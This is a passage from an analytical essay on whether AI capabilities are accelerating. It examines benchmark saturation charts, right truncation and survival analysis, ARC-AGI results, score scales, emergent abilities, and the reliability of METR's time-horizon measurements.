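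The evidence is stronger if we use a starting date chosen beforehand. Cunningham and Rush named January 2026 as the possible break, and included the Millennium list, before either problem was solved. If three solutions are scattered at random, the chance that at least two fall between January and early December 2026 is about 0.4 per cent. The study followed five lists, so allowing for having picked the most striking one would raise this chance to at most 2 per cent.

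The calculation also leaves out how people found the solutions. AI contributed to both, and it had solved none of the seven problems before. The timing of the two solutions is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is reasonable to conclude that AI has led to at least some famous problems being solved sooner.

Two solutions close together don't show that AI itself is improving faster. If its mathematical ability rose by exactly one point a year, it would solve problems needing 26.7 and 26.9 points within eleven weeks of each other, after decades without a solution, even though the pace of improvement never changed. The size of the speed-up is also unknown. Two solutions in three months is 208 times the old rate, but that rate can't last long with only four problems left on the list.

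Famous problems may also be a poor guide to the rest of mathematics. The Clay Institute chose problems whose solution would be a major event, which gives companies a reason to spend heavily on them. METR points out that even when a model works from a very general prompt, people can contribute expertise by choosing the problem and checking the answer. A company would be unlikely to make headlines by solving a problem on the computational geometers' list. At the time of the study, that list had gained only four solutions since 2010, none of them credited to AI.

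## Are benchmarks really being solved faster and faster?

A benchmark is a fixed list too, since its tasks usually stay the same after release. But researchers keep releasing new benchmarks, so any chart comparing old and new ones depends on which ones its maker picked. The most widely copied chart of this kind appears in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). Each line shows the best AI score on one benchmark as it approaches human level, and the newer lines are much steeper than the older ones. Kiela and colleagues wrote that AI used to take decades to overtake people on a benchmark, but now routinely took a few years. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), an update by Douwe Kiela and others, notes that scientists and publications had used the chart to show quickly that AI progress is accelerating.

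### How the chart is built

The original lines include MNIST (reading handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing telephone calls), ImageNet (labelling photographs), SQuAD (answering questions about a text) and GLUE (a collection of language tasks). MNIST and Switchboard date from the 1990s and GLUE from 2018. Because the tests have different scales and starting points, the chart converts each score X to

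y = (X − H)/|B − H|

where H is the human score and B is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 at human level. If the first score is 60 and people score 90, a model with 75 is halfway there, at −0.5.

The conversion makes every benchmark rise from −1 to 0, whether it starts 2 points below human level or 60. A line's average slope therefore shows only how long the benchmark took to solve, so a 2-point gain can look faster than a 60-point gain.

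"Human level" also varies from test to test, and Kiela and colleagues themselves call the usual criteria for it narrow. The definition can change even within one series of benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzle tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private tasks of the first version and scored 97 and 98 per cent, but together they solved every task. A model scoring 98.5 per cent would therefore be above human level if compared with either person, but below it if compared with the pair. For the second version, the designers kept tasks that at least two people had solved, out of between two and ten who tried, so a task that most people failed could still count as one that humans can do.

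### Tests aimed just beyond current models

Designers aim new tests at what current models can't do, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. This alone wouldn't make newer tests get solved faster. If models gain one unit of ability a year and every new test requires three units more than the best model has, every test takes three years to solve. At that steady rate, newer tests are solved faster only if the gap shrinks, for example if designers once set goals 15 units away and now set them one unit away.

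The 2023 update suggests that the margin does matter. GLUE's designers thought it was beyond the methods of the time, but models saturated it within a year and saturated its replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster. Researchers responded with much harder tests, and also began to test models with few or no worked examples. The curves for these newer tests were slightly less steep, even though models improved a lot in the years they cover, between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

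Some designers choose questions that a particular model gets wrong. On the Dynabench platform, people write examples to fool a current model, and other people check that the examples are fair. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and the designer keeps only the questions it got wrong, that model will score zero on the new test. Another model with the same overall ability but unrelated mistakes would score 70 per cent, so the top score would jump without any progress in ability.

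In practice, models share many weaknesses. On one language test built this way, models that scored above 90 per cent on older tests of the same skill stayed below 50 per cent in the later rounds. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33 per cent. The initial jump is therefore likely much smaller than in the example.

### Tests that drop out of sight

Most benchmarks never become popular enough to appear on a chart. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision from Papers With Code, then the largest repository of results. Only 51 per cent had results from three or more dates. To see how scores develop, they grouped the record-score curves by shape:

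| Shape of curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long standstill, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

Only 654 benchmarks, about 17 per cent of the total, had a curve that qualified, which required at least five entries over at least a year. A benchmark is therefore missing from the table if nobody could improve on its first few results. Many benchmarks are also missing because they failed to attract interest, and others may be missing because the repository was incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimate that it held only about a third of all record results.

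Charts that leave out unsolved tests can make newer curves look steeper. If scores on a test from 2000 stalled for fifteen years before models solved it, the test can appear on a chart today as a slow line. A test from 2023 with stalled scores would not appear yet, and researchers may abandon it before models solve it. The chart therefore shows slow successes only among the older tests.

### Scores that follow an S-curve

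Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 per cent tend to follow an S-curve, like the logistic that Modis fitted to milestones. Suppose that a model's score is

score = 100/(1 + e^(d − a))

where a is its ability and d is the difficulty of the test, and that ability grows by exactly one unit a year. Then these climbs take:

| Climb | Points gained | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 30% | 29 | 3.7 |
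| From 30% to 70% | 40 | 1.7 |
| From 90% to 99% | 9 | 2.4 |

If designers release a test when models score 30 per cent and people score 70, the test covers only the steep part of the curve. Its line rises from −1 (the starting score) to 0 (human level) in 1.7 years. On a test where models start at 90 per cent and people score 99, the same rise takes 2.4 years, so progress looks slower even though ability grows at the same rate. MNIST is an extreme case. Programs already read about 99 per cent of its digits correctly in 1998, so its long, shallow line covers less than one percentage point.

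Different tests also reach their steep parts at different times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and finds that all of them rose, but passed 90 per cent at different dates. A chart-maker who picks whichever benchmark is attracting attention will usually pick one whose score is climbing quickly. (Whether a point near the top represents as much progress as a point in the middle is a separate problem.)

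### Tests not yet solved

An average of solving times leaves out every benchmark that was still unsolved when the data were collected, a problem statisticians call right truncation. It shortens the average most for recent benchmarks, because only those solved quickly have had time to be included.

Suppose a benchmark takes 1, 2, 3 or any other whole number of years up to 8 to solve, all equally likely, whenever it came out. At the end of 2026, the results would look like this:

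| Released at the start of | Share solved so far | Average time for solved tests (years) | Share solved within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% | 4.5 | 25% |
| 2021 | 75% | 3.5 | 25% |
| 2023 | 50% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 2025 | 25% | 1.5 | 25% |

The average falls by two thirds even though tests are not being solved any faster. The last column avoids this error by giving every test the same two years and counting those not solved in that time as failures.

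Truncation can also hide a real speed-up. If tests from 2025 took only 1 to 4 years to solve, those solved by the end of 2026 would still have taken 1.5 years on average. But half of all the 2025 tests would be solved by then, instead of a quarter.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks used by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At least one model had scored 80 per cent or more on 27 of them. Of the other 25, fifteen came out in 2025, eight in 2024 and two before 2023. Deveci and Ataman infer that benchmarks saturate rapidly. Yet unsolved tests would mostly be recent even if solving times never changed. In the example above, with eight new tests a year, 28 would be unsolved at the end of 2026, and 13 of those would be less than two years old. The real figures are more heavily weighted towards recent tests, but the three companies also adopted many more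 benchmarks after 2023. The ages of unsolved tests can't show whether solving times have fallen unless we also know how many tests from each year were solved.

A study of robot benchmarks has a similar gap. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best system is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90 per cent of the tasks. Benchmarks that were hard at release took between 7 and 21 months to saturate. That range leaves out RoboDojo, the newest benchmark, because it is still unsaturated. RoboDojo may saturate soon, since the share of its tasks on which the best system is expected to succeed at least half the time rose from 11 to 44 per cent in its first four months. But if it takes three years, the published range will have left out the longest time to saturation.

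### How survival analysis corrects the average

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can't record a time of death, but they do know that each of these patients survived for at least as long as the study followed them. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes the standard methods for using such partial information. The simplest is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of cases that last longer than time t:

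S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…, up to time t

For benchmarks, d₁ would be the number solved at the earliest solving time, and n₁ the number still unsolved and under observation just before it. The other terms are the same counts for later solving times.

Eight new tests each January from 2019 to 2026 make 64 tests. Eight are solved after one year, leaving 7/8 unsolved. Of the tests still unsolved after one year, 49 have been out for at least two years, and seven of these are solved in their second year, so the share still unsolved is 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/8. Repeating this calculation for each later year shows that half the tests last longer than four years and that the average is 4.5 years, as the example assumed. The 36 solved tests alone average only 3.3 years.

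To find out whether benchmarks are being solved faster, researchers could draw one survival curve for older benchmarks and another for newer ones, then use a log-rank test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. A Cox model could adjust for differences in subject or size. These methods would not solve the problem of abandoned benchmarks, because they assume that a benchmark people stop following was as likely to be solved as the others. That assumption is wrong if people stopped because nobody was making progress.

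No published study appears to have applied survival analysis to how long AI benchmarks take to be solved. The closest parallel is *Too much information* (2022), which uses a Kaplan–Meier curve for how long programs take to solve logic formulas, some of which were still unsolved when the experiment stopped. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* uses survival analysis to study how long a task can be before an AI agent fails at it, not how long benchmarks last.

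### What sixty benchmarks show

The most detailed study of saturation is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close together that they no longer distinguish the models, and are also near the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnant.

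Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test with n questions, and scores written as fractions, it is

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Index = e^(−R²)

SE estimates how far apart two scores could be by chance. If the gap between first and fifth is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1. Five of their cases show the range:

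| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had saturation scores of at least 0.7, which counts as high, and 14 of these scored at least 0.9.

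These totals depend heavily on the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large tests don't dominate. With the usual formula, Math-500 would score 0.14 and be classed as low saturation, although the top five models all score above 98 per cent on it. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18 per cent stayed in the same category. The ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

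The index also doesn't distinguish a solved test from an unsolved one on which the top models have similar scores. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, but its top models score only about 79 per cent. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. That would raise the index even on tests that are far from solved.

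Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. The difference was not statistically significant. In the example with constant solving times, the share solved would rise much more, from 25 per cent after two years to 63 per cent after five. We would expect a nearly flat pattern if newer tests saturate faster. But it could also arise because top models now score alike on everything, or because of how the sample was chosen. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them to be included, which favours young tests that caught on quickly.

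Akhtar and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effects of different properties. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation:

| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Age | Older tests were more saturated |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated |
| Private or public test data | No meaningful difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| Multiple choice or free answers | No meaningful difference |
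| Questions built from templates | No significant difference |
| English only or multilingual | English tests were more saturated, but they were also 16 months older on average |
| Written by experts | Less saturated than others of similar age |
| Citations | No significant link after adjusting for age |

The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. The finding on private data is weak because four tests are too few to rule out a real benefit. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of an expert-written test that had remained unsaturated, but ten models now have exactly the same score on its first version.

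### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is some of the best evidence for a real speed-up, because each of its three versions has published scores from soon after its release. In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third consists of small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

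ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for new models up to November. Together with the earlier reports, it allows a comparison over similar periods after release:

| Version | Released | Score six to nine months later | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100%, on an adapted setup | 100%, on an adapted setup |

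Comparing the scores after similar periods avoids right truncation, and none of the three tests has been forgotten, but the early scores come from different kinds of competitor. The 20 per cent came from a program that searched through combinations of hand-written steps and won a 2020 contest with $20,000 in prizes. The 37.6 per cent, which ARC Prize reported in December 2025, came from a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5. By then, companies were spending far more on AI than the contestants of 2020 could. Greater effort can get tests solved sooner, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from effort and how much from better methods.

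The rise on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how the organisers ran the test. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. At the lowest reasoning effort above none, switching to the adapted setup raised its score from 17.5 to 98 per cent.

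OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got a higher score than Opus 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol by using a newer interface and two extra settings. Part of the apparent leap between July and September therefore came from a change in testing. But on the standard setup, OpenAI's score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in eight weeks.

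By November, Google and Anthropic had joined OpenAI near the top. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7.

Targeted training may explain some of the gains on the earlier versions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers trained their models on many ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour codes. Targeted training is less likely to explain gains on ARC-AGI-3, because its designers made each game different from the others and from existing video games.

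ARC-AGI-3's scoring could make steady improvement look sudden. It rewards a model for solving a level in few moves, compared with the median person who solved it. Once a frontier model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves even after they learned to win. So a model that almost understands the rules can score close to zero, and a slight improvement can raise its score close to 100. As with the two Millennium problems, a sudden success doesn't show that the underlying ability grew faster.

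The speed-up extended beyond puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security test. On Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimated that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones might last a year or two. This is an informed impression rather than a count that includes unsolved tests. Given the three ARC results, it is more likely than not that solving times have really fallen, at least for puzzles of this kind, but three tests are too few to show by how much.

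### Ceilings that hide progress

Once models reach the top of a test, further improvement no longer changes the score. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that a survey of about 50 benchmarks found minimal progress on most of them during 2022. The best score on ImageNet, for example, rose by only 0.1 percentage points from 91 per cent. An average of yearly gains on these tests would have made AI progress appear to slow in the year that ChatGPT came out.

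The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100 per cent. Ott and colleagues point out that a perfect score may be impossible if some answers in the key are wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected working solutions. On such a test, progress can appear to stop while models are still getting better at the real task.

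Ceilings also affect measures that combine many tasks. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the set that METR uses to estimate time horizons. With so few tasks left, it is hard to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

Progress over the same few months can look very different on two tests. Between June and November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at 98.5 per cent, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8 per cent in early July to 100 per cent.

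## Do AI test scores have units in which speed can be measured?

Detecting acceleration requires a scale with equal steps. Percentage scores on benchmarks rarely have them, because the size of a gain depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the designer included.

### One improvement, three curves

Suppose that tasks come in five equally spaced levels of difficulty, and that the best model masters one more level each year. Three designers each write a test of 100 tasks, but they choose different mixes:

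| Test | Tasks at levels 1 to 5 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Mostly hard tasks | 3, 6, 13, 26, 52 | 3% | 9% | 22% | 48% | 100% |
| Few tasks of middling difficulty | 40, 35, 2, 1, 22 | 40% | 75% | 77% | 78% | 100% |

The same five models improve steadily on the first test and more than double their score every year on the second. On the third they stall for two years and then seem to make a breakthrough, though all three tests rank the models in the same order. In practice nobody knows how far apart the levels are, so nobody can correct for the mix.

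For example, the original part of FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems mentioned earlier, has 300 problems, so a model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. The model may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that 60 similar problems require. The score is the same either way, so telling which happened requires looking at the problems themselves.

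Even the ranking of two models can depend on the mix of problems. Suppose one model solves 40 per cent of the original problems and 20 per cent of the harder ones in Tier 4, while another solves 60 per cent and 5 per cent. The first model scores higher overall if Tier 4 counts for more than four sevenths of the total score, and the second does if it counts for less.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A test score measures capability only if it reflects how good the model is at answering questions like those on the test, and if that skill reflects the ability people care about. Both links can be loose for ranking models, but they must be nearly exact for comparing the sizes of gains. For example, someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths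 than someone who gets four, but nobody would call them 50 per cent better.

One way to get a proper unit is to convert scores to odds, as chess ratings do. A model that answers half the questions has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the odds. Lewis accepts that this is a true ratio scale for describing who wins a game, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. That reasoning doesn't extend to programming, which involves more than answering a set of programming questions. The conversion also assumes a particular curve between ability and score. On the logistic curve used earlier, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent is one unit of ability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent is two. An index that combines many benchmarks in this way applies the same shape of curve to all of them, and it is hard to tell from the data whether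 that is right.

Some comparisons of speed need no unit. If one company's models took a year to go from 30 to 50 per cent on a test and another company's took six months, the second company's models improved faster over that range, whatever mix of tasks the range contains. But the frontier crosses each range only once, so this method can't show whether the frontier has sped up.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

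The most famous dispute about units in AI concerns "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which smaller language models scored no better than chance, while larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule.

Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and larger models are steadily more likely to get each digit right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power:

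| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct digits | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right. Scores improved steadily when they counted correct digits, but barely improved and then leapt when they counted only fully correct answers. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

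The scoring rule explains many of the sudden jumps but probably not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. On several tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The same year, Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong options.

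Partial credit isn't always the better way to score a test. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten, so the jump in usefulness is real for that person when a model starts getting every digit right. But that jump doesn't mean the model's ability to produce each correct digit improved suddenly.

### How METR turns test results into hours

Hours have equal steps and a true zero, so they avoid one of the problems with percentages. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is the main attempt to measure AI in such a unit.

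The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from 66 software actions that take seconds or minutes to projects of up to about 30 hours. People with relevant skills and an average of about five years' experience try to complete each task as quickly as possible. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four attempts, but that METR had no valid times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

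Each AI model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a note by Alexander Barry on modelling assumptions. It amounts to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Groups of similar tasks count for less per task, so that a large group doesn't dominate.

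For a model with a time horizon of two hours and β = 1, the curve gives:

| Length of task | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

METR also often reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is 30 minutes for this model. It has grown at a similar rate, but the agreement is weak confirmation because, as METR (2026) points out, both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on long tasks can even lower the 80 per cent horizon by making the curve shallower.

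A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

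### How good are the human times?

Much of the criticism of the time horizon, including Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026), concerns the people METR compares the models with. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that people had been timed on only five of them. Researchers or outside experts estimated how long people would take on the other 26, which matter most for the newest models.

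Leaving out failed attempts creates a selection effect, much as averaging only the benchmarks that models have already solved does. If one person gives up on a task after five hours and another finishes it in three, only the three hours count towards the task length, even though the first person might have needed ten. This makes the task lengths too short, and so the time horizons are too short as well. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent.

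Other errors go the opposite way. METR's contractors had never seen the code before, and METR concedes that they probably took longer than an expert would on the same work in an ordinary job. On maintenance tasks from METR's own software, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

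These errors matter much less for the rate of growth. If every human time were ten times too long, every time horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Correcting the error would lower the line on a logarithmic plot and, at one doubling every seven months, delay the arrival of any given time horizon by about 23 months.

An error in the recorded times changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, which could produce such an error. If the recorded times were accurate for five-minute tasks but half as long as they should be for ten-hour ones, the growth between them would be 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, about 14 per cent faster than it looked. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data. In every variation that could be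 tested, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would, however, move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### Doubling times

METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and calculated the trend again:

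| Models released | Doubling time with the old suite | Doubling time with the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly change, because METR reused the old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other two rows, doubling times fell by about a fifth even though no AI model had changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. The three mixes in the first example had the same effect on percentages, so a unit with a true zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

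The doubling time differs on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose human completion times were estimated separately, METR found a doubling time of under three months. It also found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though with very different time horizons.

The gap between the rows of the table also raises the question of a speed-up. If growth since 2019 had been perfectly steady, all three rows would show the same doubling time. (Lewis suspects that the join between METR's short and long tasks produced some of the change.)

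### Where ten times longer is hardly harder

On a logarithmic plot, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to test whether the two steps are equally hard for AI.

Their method gives every AI model an ability α and every task a difficulty θ, and sets

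log(odds of success) = α − βθ

METR's formula is the special case in which difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of that relationship, requiring only that longer tasks are never easier on average. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that they weren't fitting noise, they split the groups of related tasks into five parts, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Their curves beat a version of METR's method on all twelve accuracy measures they tried.

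In the flat stretch, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one. A model that can do half of the 3-minute tasks can therefore do nearly half of the 30-minute tasks, and a small improvement can raise its time horizon tenfold. Raising it another tenfold, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. The models whose horizons METR puts between 2 and 15 minutes are mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original margins of error. The flat stretch may also be why the two GPT-4 estimates, both under ten minutes, moved so much when METR changed its tasks.

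A second finding partly supports METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to the range of METR's time horizons and found the two almost identical (R² = 0.996). A high R² means little by itself when both series rise, but the ability scores also matched METR's figures visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. By assuming a straight line, METR had more or less plotted ability and labelled it in minutes. Those labels are misleading in the flat stretch, but the slope is more trustworthy because equal distances on the chart correspond to roughly equal steps in the odds of success on METR's tasks.

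METR's suite ends at tasks of about 30 hours, so none of this can be checked for longer ones. There could be another range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, where time horizons would grow quickly with little improvement in the models, or a range over which difficulty rises steeply, where time horizons would barely grow even if the models improved a lot.

### The newest models are the hardest to measure

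In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model, under different assumptions. METR's standard figure was 12 hours.

| Change in method | Effect on the 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves for success against task length | Up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks that METR has never published | 40% lower |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
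| Correction for errors in the human times | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |
| A different sample of tasks | Often half or double |

Oddly, one of Barry's tests shows that Opus 4.6's time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

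The correction for errors in the human times deals with another selection effect. Barry estimates that four fifths of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated. Barry added more noise to the data in simulations, measured how much the time horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate what they would be without any noise. The method is rough, and he warns against relying on the exact figures.

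Most of these changes affect the newest models more than the older ones, which matters for a claim of acceleration because lowering only the last points on a chart makes its end less steep. According to the note, errors in the human times made no substantial difference to 50 per cent horizons for models before Opus 4.5. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes in two and a half months, a doubling time of 1.9 months. Barry's correction for noise reduces the Opus 4.6 figure to 458 minutes. If the Opus 4.5 figure stays the same, the doubling time becomes 3.9 months, which is slower than the trend since 2024 (2.9 months) and close to the trend since 2023 (4.3 months).

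METR also corrected a mistake that had exaggerated growth. Until March 2026, its program included an extra term that made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the estimated time horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, by up to about a fifth for the most recent models.

Sampling error is larger than any of these effects. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she had concluded that this was much too conservative, though she doesn't take the Opus 4.6 estimate literally and based her conclusion on other evidence as well.

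When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added no further models measured with those tasks.

### Does the method produce the exponential?

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, claims that the straight line on METR's chart follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Whenever a new model solves one more task, its estimated horizon rises by about the factor needed to stay on that line. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. A commenter points out that many other curves also fit the results and still give exponential growth.

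The reply is correct about the curve, but the length of the tasks matters more. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale, from seconds to a day or more. Lewis calculates that each rise of 6 percentage points in the score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, whether the score goes from 40 to 46 per cent or from 60 to 66. If the score rises by the same number of points each year, the time horizon grows exponentially, for much the same reason that events spread evenly over a logarithmic timeline formed a straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

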